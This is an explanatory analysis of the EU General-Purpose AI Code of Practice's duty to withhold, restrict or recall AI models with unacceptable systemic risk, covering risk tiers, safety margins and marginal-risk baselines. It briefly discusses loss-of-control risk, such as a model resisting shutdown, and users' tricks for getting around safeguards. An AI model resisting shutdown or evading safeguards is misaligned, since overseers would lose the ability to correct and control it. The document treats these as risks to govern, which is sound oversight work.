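# The duty to withhold or restrict AI models under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

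## The Code of Practice and the providers it binds

Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise to develop, market or use each of their most advanced AI models only if they have determined that its systemic risks (roughly, its risks of large-scale harm) are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or may soon become so, the company must act, which can mean restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, or keeping it off the market. The company must then reduce the risks and assess them again.

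This duty not to proceed is Measure 4.2 of the Code. The Code is a voluntary document that helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Measure 4.2 is only a few lines long, but readers need the Act to understand nearly every term in it.

### Models with systemic risk

The Act distinguishes an AI system, the working product such as a chatbot, from an AI model, the trained component inside it. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an official online copy of the Act's definitions, describes a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into many different downstream products. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are obvious examples.

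According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Only providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk have heavier obligations, and the Code's safety and security chapter applies only to them.

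The definition of this class depends on two others in Article 3. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A systemic risk is a risk specific to those capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

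On its face, the word "specific" excludes any harm that a much weaker model could cause just as easily, however serious the harm is. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the risks the Commission has in mind are incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, humans losing control of a model, cyberattacks, the harmful manipulation of people, and threats to fundamental rights. Article 3 defines "risk" as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so a small chance of a catastrophe can qualify.

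The Act presumes that a model belongs to the class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations on decimal numbers. A provider whose model exceeds that threshold must notify the Commission, but may argue that the model does not belong in the class. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as part of the class.

The threshold doesn't perfectly match the definition. The European Commission describes systemic risks as those of the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or of other models with an equivalent impact, so the models this definition covers change as the technology advances. Because the threshold is a fixed number, it will cover more and more models that are no longer close to the most advanced as training runs grow. This is presumably one reason the Commission has the threshold under review.

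### From Article 55 to the Code

Article 55 of the Act places four obligations on the provider of a model with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track and report serious incidents, and give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection.

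None of these Article 55 obligations mentions withholding a model. One can infer a duty to withhold when a provider has no other way to mitigate a risk, but the article sets no level at which a risk becomes too high. Measure 4.2 of the Code links the risk assessment to a decision about whether to hold the model back, so the force of the duty depends a good deal on the Code's legal standing.

That standing comes from Article 56, which provides for codes of practice, and Article 55, which lets a provider rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard (a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request). Thirteen independent experts wrote this Code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) from the IDPC, Malta's data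 protection authority. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed the Code as an adequate voluntary tool (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter has ten commitments, which are reproduced in Alexander Zacherl's unofficial online copy, *Code of Practice* (2025). A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it manages systemic risk (Commitment 1). For each model, it identifies the systemic risks (2), analyses them through evaluations, modelling and estimates (3), and decides whether they are acceptable and therefore whether to proceed (4). It puts safety mitigations in place (5) and protects the model against theft and unauthorised release (6). Before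 placing the model on the market, it sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models (7). The last three commitments cover responsibility inside the company (8), serious incident reporting (9), and record-keeping and published summaries (10). The stated purposes of Commitments 1, 5 and 6 also use the word "acceptable", so a large part of the chapter either informs the decision in Commitment 4 or carries it out.

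### In what sense the Code is voluntary

Signing the Code is optional, but the obligations in Article 55 of the Act apply to providers whether or not they sign. A provider that does not sign must show by other adequate means that it complies.

The Commission's incentives all favour signing the Code. When it invited companies to sign, it wrote that it would focus its enforcement for signatories on monitoring their adherence to the Code, and it offered them more predictability and less administrative work. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, a French law firm's commentary, adds that the Commission had announced stricter controls for companies that don't sign. According to Bertuzzi, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing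 American companies to sign. "Forcing" goes too far, since a company can refuse and comply with the law another way.

The Code's objectives include the caveat that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, so a signatory can still be found in breach. UGGC Avocats describes the benefit of signing as a presumption of compliance, which is hard to reconcile with that wording. Under Article 55, a provider gains that presumption by complying with harmonised standards, whereas it can only rely on a code of practice to help demonstrate compliance.

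So a signatory could follow Measure 4.2 fully, conclude that a risk is acceptable, and still be in breach of Article 55 if its assessment or mitigations were inadequate. The reverse also seems possible. A signatory that releases a model in breach of Measure 4.2 has broken a commitment, but the binding rule is Article 55, and the company could in principle still try to show that it met that rule by other means. Its case would be weak, because it had abandoned the method it told the Commission it would use.

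### Who has signed

On 1 August 2025, Euronews reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign (Kroet, 2025). In September 2026, the Commission's list had 21 full signatories. The Commission gives no reason for the lower number, though it warns that some signatories may not appear on the list immediately. Of the 21, five are large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and ServiceNow) and six are well-known AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs). The other ten are WRITER, Pleias, Open Hippo, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Bria AI, Almawave and AI Studio Delta.

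The list of signatories also overstates how many companies the duty currently affects. The Commission says the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and these are the most likely to have a model in the systemic-risk class. For many of the smaller firms, the commitment presumably does not yet apply to any model they sell.

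xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the safety and security chapter and nothing else. This is a slightly odd selection, since it took on the chapter with the heaviest commitments and left the two lighter ones. For the duty not to proceed it makes no difference: xAI is bound by its signature in the same way as OpenAI or Google. It must show by alternative adequate means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

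According to UGGC Avocats, Meta announced its refusal to sign the Code on 18 July 2025, eight days after it came out. Soares found that Meta had still not signed at the end of July 2026. Around that time Meta agreed to sign a different EU code, on the labelling of AI-generated content, as its European policy chief explained in Reinisch's *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026). Over 180 organisations have signed that code, which contains nothing like Measure 4.2. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers of widely used models, are also not on the Commission's list of signatories to the general-purpose Code.

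Under Article 2, the Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether the provider is based in the EU or in a third country. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the article in its current form. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba must therefore comply with Article 55 for any model it covers that they offer in the EU, although they have not promised to follow the Code's procedure for deciding whether to offer it.

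### Putting a model on the market and taking it off

Measure 4.2 takes its list of possible responses from EU product law, where each term has a fixed meaning. Article 3 defines four relevant terms.

| Term | Meaning in Article 3 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Making available on the market | Supplying something for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, for payment or free of charge | AI systems and general-purpose AI models |
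| Placing on the market | Making something available on the EU market for the first time | AI systems and general-purpose AI models |
| Withdrawal | Any measure that aims to stop something in the supply chain from being made available on the market | AI systems only |
| Recall | Any measure that aims to get something back from deployers, take it out of service or disable its use | AI systems only |

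The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as placed on the market when a provider first makes it available through an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to the model), a download, a cloud service or an application. A company that never offers its model separately can also place it on the market by building it into its own product. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for purely internal processes, but it does not cover models with systemic risk. Supplying a model for free also counts if it happens in the course of a commercial activity. It is less clear whether an update to an existing model counts, because the Commission does not treat every modification as a new model.

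The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems, and the amendments of July 2026 did not change this, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* confirms. But the Code applies both words to models, and so do the Act's enforcement provisions. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), also from artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists model recalls among the actions the Commission can take.

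The definitions are best applied to models by analogy, so that withdrawal stops further supply of a model and recall also covers the copies or access that customers already have. Article 3 defines recall in terms of deployers, the organisations and professionals using an AI system, but a model often goes to other companies that build systems on top of it. The analogy has to extend to those companies, because a recall that left them out would fail to achieve much of its purpose.

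How much the difference matters depends on how the provider supplies the model. If customers reach it only through an API, the provider still holds the only copy, and switching off access both withdraws and recalls the model. If the provider has published the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained network, it can withdraw the model by taking down its own download page, but it has no reliable way to disable the copies on other people's computers. The decision before release is therefore almost the only effective chance to restrict an openly released model.

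### The timetable

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 and confirmed it as a compliance tool on 1 August. The Act's obligations for providers of general-purpose models, including Article 55, began to apply on 2 August.

The Commission could not enforce these obligations for the first year. Its powers to investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines started on 2 August 2026. Reports that the EU has delayed the AI Act refer to the rules for high-risk AI systems. According to Help Net Security, the package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus moved those rules to December 2027 and August 2028, while enforcement against model providers began on schedule.

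Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The extra time probably matters less than it seems, because the leading companies replace their strongest models within months, and each replacement that counts as a new model falls under the rules from the day it reaches the EU market.

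## How a provider decides whether a risk is acceptable

Measure 4.1 of the Code leaves each signatory to decide what level of risk is acceptable. The signatory writes its own rules, called acceptance criteria, justifies them in its Framework, and applies them to the model with an allowance for error. According to Zacherl's copy of the Code, it applies them after identifying and analysing the model's systemic risks. It must complete the whole process before placing the model on the market, and again if circumstances change materially.

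### Identifying the risks

Every signatory has to assess four risks, whatever its model is like. Appendix 1.4 of the Code calls them the specified systemic risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents with such materials, for instance by making a weapon significantly easier to develop.
- **Loss of control:** humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
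- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

The signatory must also search for other risks by listing what its model could cause in each of the five areas of harm in the Act's definition of systemic risk. The Code's examples range from major accidents to the concentration of power. The signatory then keeps only the risks that meet the rest of the definition. This probably removes many of them, such as biased outputs, which are not specific to the most advanced models.

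According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), the list of four risks was a compromise. Participants in the negotiations disagreed about whether to concentrate on extreme risks or give fundamental rights equal weight, and the final list mentions fundamental rights only briefly, under harmful manipulation. As a result, a signatory must assess cyber offence because it is on the list, but assesses a threat to privacy only if it concludes from its own search that the threat is systemic.

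### Analysing and estimating them

For each risk, the signatory develops scenarios in which the harm could occur and then gathers evidence. Some of the evidence is not specific to the model, such as incident databases, forecasts and studies of what other models on the market can do. The rest comes from evaluations of the model itself, including standard tests, attempts by experts to provoke dangerous behaviour, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model's help.

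A test is useful here only if it draws out everything the model can do, a process the Code calls elicitation. The signatory's testers must be at least as good at elicitation as the attackers in its scenarios, and must give the model the kinds of tools it is likely to have in real use. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it qualifies for an exemption or the signatory has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. If the search found none, the signatory must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

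The provider's judgement affects the result even at this stage. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so when it refused a test task, the testers couldn't tell whether it could have done the task. OpenAI counted the refusals as successes, preferring to overestimate the model's abilities. Another company could count them as failures and report a much lower score from the same test.

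The signatory then models how the capability could lead to harm and estimates the harm's probability and severity. For example, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this numerically for nine kinds of attack, including ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For each one, the researchers estimate the risk first assuming that attackers make no significant use of AI, and then assuming that they use it fully. The difference between the two estimates is the risk that AI adds.

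The Code doesn't require numbers, so a signatory can rate a risk as "moderate" or "critical", or describe it as unlikely but high-impact. This is understandable, since some of the risks have no track record. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no relevant historical data on loss of control, for example, and that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision. But it is hard to check whether a signatory has applied a word like "moderate" consistently from one model to the next.

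### Tiers and other criteria

The signatory next compares these findings with its acceptance criteria. For the four specified risks, the criteria must include measurable systemic risk tiers. The signatory must define these tiers by what models can do, and may add other elements, such as a model's propensities (what it tends to do) or estimates of risk.

At least one tier must be a level that the model has not reached. Otherwise the model could pass the highest tier, and the company would have no way to describe its new level. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

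A risk can reach a tier and still be acceptable, even for a very capable model, if the provider's safeguards are good enough. The Framework has to describe which safeguards the provider would need at each tier. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes a template for writing a Framework. An older METR template defines an unacceptable tier as one where the risk would be unacceptable "without adequate safety and security measures". The provider decides how its tiers work, so it could also set a level at which no safeguards would be enough.

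Using capabilities to decide whether a risk is acceptable is controversial because they measure risk only indirectly. A capability threshold shows that a harm is possible, but often doesn't account for how many people would attempt it or how well defended their targets are. Marta Ziosi was a vice-chair of one of the groups that wrote the Code's safety and security chapter. She and her colleagues contrast capability thresholds with the practice in older industries, which set numerical limits on risk. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight hours. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

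The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) describes an alternative, sorting systems into tiers by their expected harm. A signatory can include such estimates in its tiers but can't replace the capability element with them. This is probably because a company can test before release whether a model can find a software vulnerability, but has no comparable test for how many criminals will use it to do so.

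A provider may use other criteria instead of tiers only if tiers are unsuitable for the risk and the risk is not one of the specified four. Threats to fundamental rights are the most obvious candidates for other criteria, because they often don't depend on how capable a model is. Loss of control is one of the four, so the provider must define tiers for it, even though whether a model would resist being shut down depends on its propensities as well as its abilities. The sensible solution is to include propensities in the tiers, which the Code allows.

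Under the Code, each identified risk must be acceptable, and so must the overall risk. Because each risk must be acceptable on its own, a provider can't use excellent protection against biological misuse to make up for an unacceptable cyber risk. Ziosi and colleagues note that some established methods let a company accept one danger because it has reduced another by at least as much.

The requirement for the overall risk covers cases where several risks are each just low enough to accept but too high when combined. One risk can also increase another. For example, a model that is good at breaking into computers might also be more able to escape human control. The Code gives no method for combining risks, and Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' frameworks often don't have one either. It isn't obvious how to add a risk of election manipulation to a risk of a chemical attack. For now, senior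 staff probably make the overall judgement by looking at all the results together and asking whether they are still comfortable with the risk.

### The safety margin

A provider can't simply compare a test score with a tier, because the score may be wrong or may soon be out of date. The Code therefore requires a safety margin, which must take three kinds of uncertainty into account:

- **The source of the risk may change.** The model may become more capable after the assessment, for instance.
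- **The assessment may be inaccurate.** Testers may have failed to draw out the model's full abilities, or similar assessments may have been wrong in the past.
- **The safeguards may not work as well as expected.** People may find ways to get around them or switch them off.

The Code sets no minimum size for the margin and requires only that it be "appropriate for the systemic risk". The following invented example shows how much the size of the margin can affect whether a risk counts as acceptable.

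A provider has a cyber tier that begins when a model succeeds at 50% of the tasks in a test suite. Below that level, the provider considers the risk acceptable with its ordinary safeguards. At 50% or above, it accepts the risk only if the safeguards block at least 95% of expert testers' attempts to get help with an attack.

The new model scores 38%, 12 points below the tier's 50% threshold. But outside users have sometimes got much better results from the provider's earlier models than its own testers did, so the provider adds 15 points for under-elicitation. The adjusted score is 53%, so the provider treats the model as having reached the tier.

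The result now depends on the evidence for the safeguards, which blocked 98% of attempts in testing. Attackers will presumably find new methods, so the provider has to lower this figure too. The safeguards pass if it deducts 2 points, which leaves 96%, but fail if it deducts 5, which leaves 93%.

| Points added for under-elicitation | Adjusted score | Result if safeguards count as 96% effective | Result if safeguards count as 93% effective |
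|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 10 | 48% | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 12 | 50% | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
| 15 | 53% | Acceptable | Not acceptable |

The results in the table all use the same model and test scores and differ only in their allowances. A provider eager to release the model could avoid the stricter test of its safeguards by adding 11 points instead of 15.

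The 15 points also cover only one kind of uncertainty. If the provider expected new tools to raise the model's score by 5 points after release, even a 10-point allowance for under-elicitation would bring the total to 53%. If the 50% tier was the highest in its Framework, the provider would then have to define a higher one, because the Code requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached.

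The weaker the evidence, the larger the allowances should be. A provider has good reason to deduct only 2 points if its safeguards have survived months of attacks by outside experts, but not if its own staff tested them for a week. The Code similarly requires evaluations to examine safeguards more closely the more the decision depends on those safeguards.

Companies don't seem to have taken this part of the Code very seriously. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often set their thresholds without any safety margin.

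### The provider's own pass mark

The main objection to Measure 4.1 is that the company that wants to sell the model also sets the criteria for whether its risks are acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation, a regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major regulatory framework for AI has yet defined acceptable risk in measurable terms.

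The criteria companies have published so far give the objection some support. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework only 4% for how it set risk tolerance, the amount of risk the developer was willing to accept. The developer had promised to bring risks to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level without saying what that level was. The evaluators wanted it to state a maximum for each kind of risk, ideally as a probability and an amount of harm.

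The Code limits the criteria a provider can write by requiring it to justify how they ensure that each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. This is somewhat circular, since nobody has defined "acceptable" independently of the criteria. But the provider must still explain how its tiers relate to harm, which it can't do for a threshold it picked only because its next model would stay below it.

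The tiers must also be "appropriate", which the Code's glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The tiers would fail that test if a model could cause a disaster long before it reached the lowest one, however precisely the provider could measure them.

A Framework must be state-of-the-art, which the glossary defines as being at the forefront of research, governance and technology. This goes beyond best practice, defined as what providers accept among themselves, so a signatory can't defend weak criteria just by showing that its competitors' criteria are equally weak. But the research is much better at supplying methods for estimating risk than limits on how much risk to accept. It can help a company estimate how many more ransomware attacks a model would lead to, but not decide what number would be unacceptable.

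Finally, the Code requires signatories to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If a provider tied its cyber tier to an outdated test that no longer distinguished dangerous models from harmless ones, the tier would be measurable and based on capabilities, but it would defeat the purpose of having tiers. The Code's recitals also endorse the precautionary principle where the science doesn't yet allow a complete assessment. This makes it harder for a provider to treat a lack of evidence as proof of safety.

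CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defends the system on different grounds, arguing that providers choose in advance how much risk to accept, so they can't adjust their tolerance when they want to release a particular model. This is partly right, since a company would find it embarrassing to change a written threshold from 50% to 60%. But the Code lets signatories update their Frameworks if they explain each change and give the AI Office the new version. These requirements make it risky to move a threshold just before a release, but they don't prohibit it.

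The Code also doesn't settle whether a provider may accept a higher risk because a model is very useful. Ziosi and colleagues report that some companies' frameworks weigh benefits against risks. Measure 4.1 doesn't mention benefits, and an interpretation focused on reducing systemic risk gives providers little basis for considering them. A provider could still argue that people routinely consider benefits when deciding which risks are acceptable.

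Together, these rules should work against obviously inadequate criteria. They are much less useful when a provider chooses the most convenient of several reasonable options. In the example above, the Code does not determine whether the tier should begin at 50% or 60%, and a company could probably write a respectable justification for either. Martino Lena similarly criticizes the Code for requiring justification but leaving providers to decide what counts as an adequate one.

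She wants the AI Office to maintain a public list of the points at which developers make such value judgements, so that it can compare their choices. She doesn't think regulators should set fixed safety standards, because the technology changes too quickly. The list seems a good idea, though a limited one. The AI Office can't easily prove that a company's 50% threshold is too high, but it would have good reason to question it if every other company used 30%.

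### Similarly safe or safer models

Appendix 2 of the Code reduces the work for models that are no more dangerous than one that has already passed. The provider compares its new model with this "safe reference model" one risk at a time, so a model could qualify for lighter treatment on biological risks but not on cyber offence.

A safe reference model must satisfy three conditions. First, it must have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have passed the full assessment and had its Model Report delivered to the AI Office. Second, the provider must know enough about the model, which the Code assumes for the provider's own models. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable.

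The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if:

- the provider does not foresee any materially different way in which the harm could occur;
- the model scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of its general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk; and
- the provider knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

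The provider has to include a sufficiently wide safety margin in this comparison too.

If a model qualifies, the provider doesn't have to use independent outside evaluators for that risk or give them free access to the model after release. Measure 4.1 still requires the provider to determine that the model's risks are acceptable. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another one or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

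This arrangement is reasonable for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. It shouldn't help with a company's most capable new model, which will normally score higher than any earlier model. The exception for older models is more generous, since they never had to pass the Code's assessment. When the Code came out, its drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models. Any of these could serve as a reference model unless there is reason to think its risks are unacceptable. They are now well behind the best models, so the exception is becoming less important.

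If a provider could use each similarly safe model as the reference for the next one, many small increases in risk could also add up to a large one. The wording could be clearer, but the better reading is that the Code doesn't allow this, because a reference model must have been through the full assessment and a model excused from part of it has not.

### Counting only the risk a model adds

A provider might argue that its model is acceptable because people can already do the same harm with a rival's model. This argument is about marginal risk, which is how much a model changes the risk compared with some baseline. The alternative is to assess absolute risk, the total amount of risk.

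A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline it is compared with. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date and the company's own previous model. It describes marginal risk as a generally sensible measure that is easier to estimate than absolute risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines without modern AI from those that include the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers do not consistently say which kind they use.

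Measuring a model's risk against a baseline without AI fits the Code fairly well. Three of the four specified risks involve comparisons, such as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers, and a provider can't judge whether its model has lowered a barrier without knowing how high it was before. A provider can reasonably treat its model as adding no risk when it gives information that anyone can find in a library.

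A baseline that includes rivals' models is much harder to justify. The strongest argument for one is that withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is easily available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a new openly released model adds very little risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. The Code accepts similar reasoning in one place. Commitment 6, on protecting models against theft, does not apply to a model less capable than one whose parameters are already available for public download.

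But that exemption covers only security, and Commitment 4 has no equivalent. The tiers also suggest the opposite, since a provider must define them by capabilities. If a model succeeds at 53% of the tasks in a cyber test, that result doesn't change when a rival releases a model that succeeds at 60%.

Appendix 2 is even harder to reconcile with the argument. It lets a provider rely on a comparison with another company's model only if the provider has all the information it would need to assess that model itself, including the parameters. This rules out practically every rival model available only through an API. The other model must also meet the conditions for a safe reference model. These restrictions would be pointless if a provider could get a better result under Measure 4.1 by comparing its model with any dangerous product on the market.

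Such restrictions make sense because individually acceptable increases in risk can add up. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company accepts any model that raises the yearly probability of a catastrophe by less than 0.1 percentage points compared with the models already available. Ten successive releases could each add 0.09 points and be accepted, raising the probability by 0.9 points in total. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could make the total risk grow exponentially. A provider might also release its model's parameters in response to a rival's model that is available only through an API. If the rival then withdrew its model, the provider's could be the only dangerous one left in circulation.

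The argument hardly works for loss of control. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that this risk has no real baseline, because nobody can lose control of an AI model that doesn't exist. Criminals might use a rival's model in place of the provider's, but the risk that a rival loses control of its model does not make it safer for the provider to lose control of its own.

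The Code does not explicitly forbid criteria that count only the risk a model adds, so a signatory could try to justify them. Its case would be strongest for a misuse risk where anyone can already download an equally capable model that can't be recalled. Even then, it would have to define tiers based on capabilities and explain why the overall risk was acceptable, not just why its own contribution was small. Some companies' own policies go further by letting them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. A signatory that relied on such a clause to pass Measure 4.1 would have a weak case.

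## What follows when a risk is not acceptable

Under Measure 4.2 of the safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*), signatories "will only proceed" with developing a model, making it available on the market or using it if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. The measure's second paragraph sets out what they must do otherwise.

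The opening sentence has no exceptions, even for a model that is very useful or badly behind schedule. This looks deliberate, because the drafters chose weaker language elsewhere. For example, signatories promise only "best efforts" to gather the information they need to forecast when they will reach a higher risk tier.

### When the duty applies

The second paragraph applies when the risks "are not determined to be acceptable", so the burden is on the company to show that the model is safe enough. This covers unresolved cases as well as findings that the risks are unacceptable. For example, if the testers run out of time, or two evaluations contradict each other and nobody can explain why, the company has to wait.

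The second paragraph also applies when a risk is acceptable today but the company can reasonably foresee that it "soon" won't be, for instance because it plans to let the model run code on users' computers next month, or because a trick for getting around the safeguards is spreading online. The company must then ensure that the risks "are and will remain acceptable" before it proceeds. The opening sentence of the first paragraph alone would allow it to go ahead in such cases, since the risk is still acceptable.

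The Code does not define "soon". The safety margin must already allow for foreseeable changes, so a careful company should catch many of these cases when it first assesses the model. The extra trigger probably matters most for models that are already on the market.

The phrase "prior to proceeding" also applies to a model that customers are already using, because a company proceeds with a model for as long as it keeps supplying it. Making a model available means supplying it, and a provider supplies a model for as long as it sells access. Withdrawal and recall would also have no purpose in Measure 4.2 if the measure applied only before launch.

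### A hold with a way back

When either trigger applies, the signatory must take "appropriate measures". In particular, it must:

1. keep the model off the market, restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary";
2. add safety mitigations, security mitigations or both; and
3. identify and analyse the systemic risks again, and decide again whether they are acceptable.

The requirements are joined by "and", so a company must meet all of them. A company that withdraws a model and puts it back unchanged a month later has not complied, even if nothing went wrong in the meantime. A company that adds a filter must also test whether the filter reduced the risk enough.

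Read literally, the list is too strict when a company held a model back only because its tests were inconclusive, and better tests then show that the risk was already acceptable. The company would still have to add new mitigations that the model doesn't need. The AI Office is unlikely to insist on this, since the Code requires only "appropriate" measures, and unnecessary ones aren't appropriate.

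Under Measure 1.2, a signatory doing a new assessment can keep the parts of its earlier one that are still appropriate. For example, if the problem was a weak filter against cyber misuse, it probably doesn't need to repeat its biological tests, but it does have to assess the overall risk again.

Passing the second time can still be harder than passing the first. In the earlier invented example, the provider's safeguards had to block at least 95% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack. They blocked 98% in testing, and the provider lowered that figure to 96% before releasing the model. Two months later, users discovered a new trick that reduced the share of attempts blocked to 88%.

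The provider limits cyber-related requests to security firms it has vetted, builds a better filter and tests it. The new filter blocks 99% of attempts. The safety margin has to take into account how accurate similar assessments have been, and the last one was 10 points too high. If the provider deducts 10 points this time, the result is 89% and the model fails, whereas deducting 2 points again would give 97% and allow the provider to reopen the service to everyone. To pass with the larger deduction, the provider would need either much better evidence for the filter or a different kind of safeguard.

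CSET (2025) describes a process that providers must repeat until every identified risk is acceptable. A signatory can repeat this process any number of times. If nothing it tries makes the risks acceptable, the hold continues, so a temporary hold can become permanent in practice without anyone deciding that it should.

Measure 4.2 sets no deadline for starting or ending a hold, which is strange because the Code sets precise deadlines elsewhere. For example, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning of the model's involvement, but the Code doesn't say how quickly the signatory must restrict or withdraw the model. The best reading is "immediately", since the measure's opening sentence allows no grace period. In practice, a company could spend weeks deciding whether its old assessment is still valid, and it would be hard to prove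 afterwards when it should have known that it wasn't.

Nobody outside the company has to agree that the hold can end. The staff who found the risk unacceptable in March can find it acceptable in April, when the company may be losing a great deal of money on an idle model. The Framework must describe whether outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to proceed, but "they don't" is a permitted answer. The AI Office receives the Model Report without having to approve it. (The Commission has enforcement powers of its own, but they come from the Act and not from Measure 4.2.)

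A signatory can also withdraw from the Code at any time, as the European Commission confirms. It would then have to show in some other way that it complies with Article 55, and withdrawing during a dispute over a dangerous model would weaken its case.

### Keeping a model off the market

The simplest of the four market steps is not to release the model. Before a first release, the model is already off the market, so most of the effort goes into the mitigations and the new assessment.

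The provider must not place the model on the EU market in any form. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list several ways of doing so besides a public launch, such as putting the model in a software library, handing over a physical copy or installing it on a customer's own computers. A company that announced a delay to its public launch but installed the model for one large EU customer would already have placed it on the market.

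The provider also cannot avoid the duty to withhold or restrict a model by renaming it. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run, the main training stage that builds its general abilities, and treats anything the provider later develops from that run as the same model. If a provider retrains a withheld model slightly and calls it version 2, the unresolved risks still apply to it.

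But a provider doesn't necessarily have to treat every version alike. In the glossary of Samwald and colleagues, "model" refers to whichever versions are relevant in context. When a provider assesses risk, these include the most advanced versions, with and without safeguards. When it decides what to release, it can presumably offer a version with strong safeguards and withhold the one without them. Companies normally do this anyway, since the unprotected version is mainly useful to their own testers and outside evaluators.

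### Restricting supply

Measure 4.2 gives two examples of restriction, changing the licence and changing the rules on use. Measure 5.1, on safety mitigations, adds a more useful example, staging access. The provider can first offer the model only to vetted users through an API, then admit more people as it learns from monitoring existing users. It can also withhold the model's parameters at first.

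These restrictions differ in strength. A rule against using a model for cyberattacks will not stop someone already willing to break the law, but it becomes useful when the provider hosts the model, looks for violations and closes the accounts responsible. Vetting works earlier, because an unknown attacker never gets an account. It can also preserve much of a model's value, for example by letting established laboratories use biological capabilities that others could misuse. The Code's recitals encourage such targeted methods.

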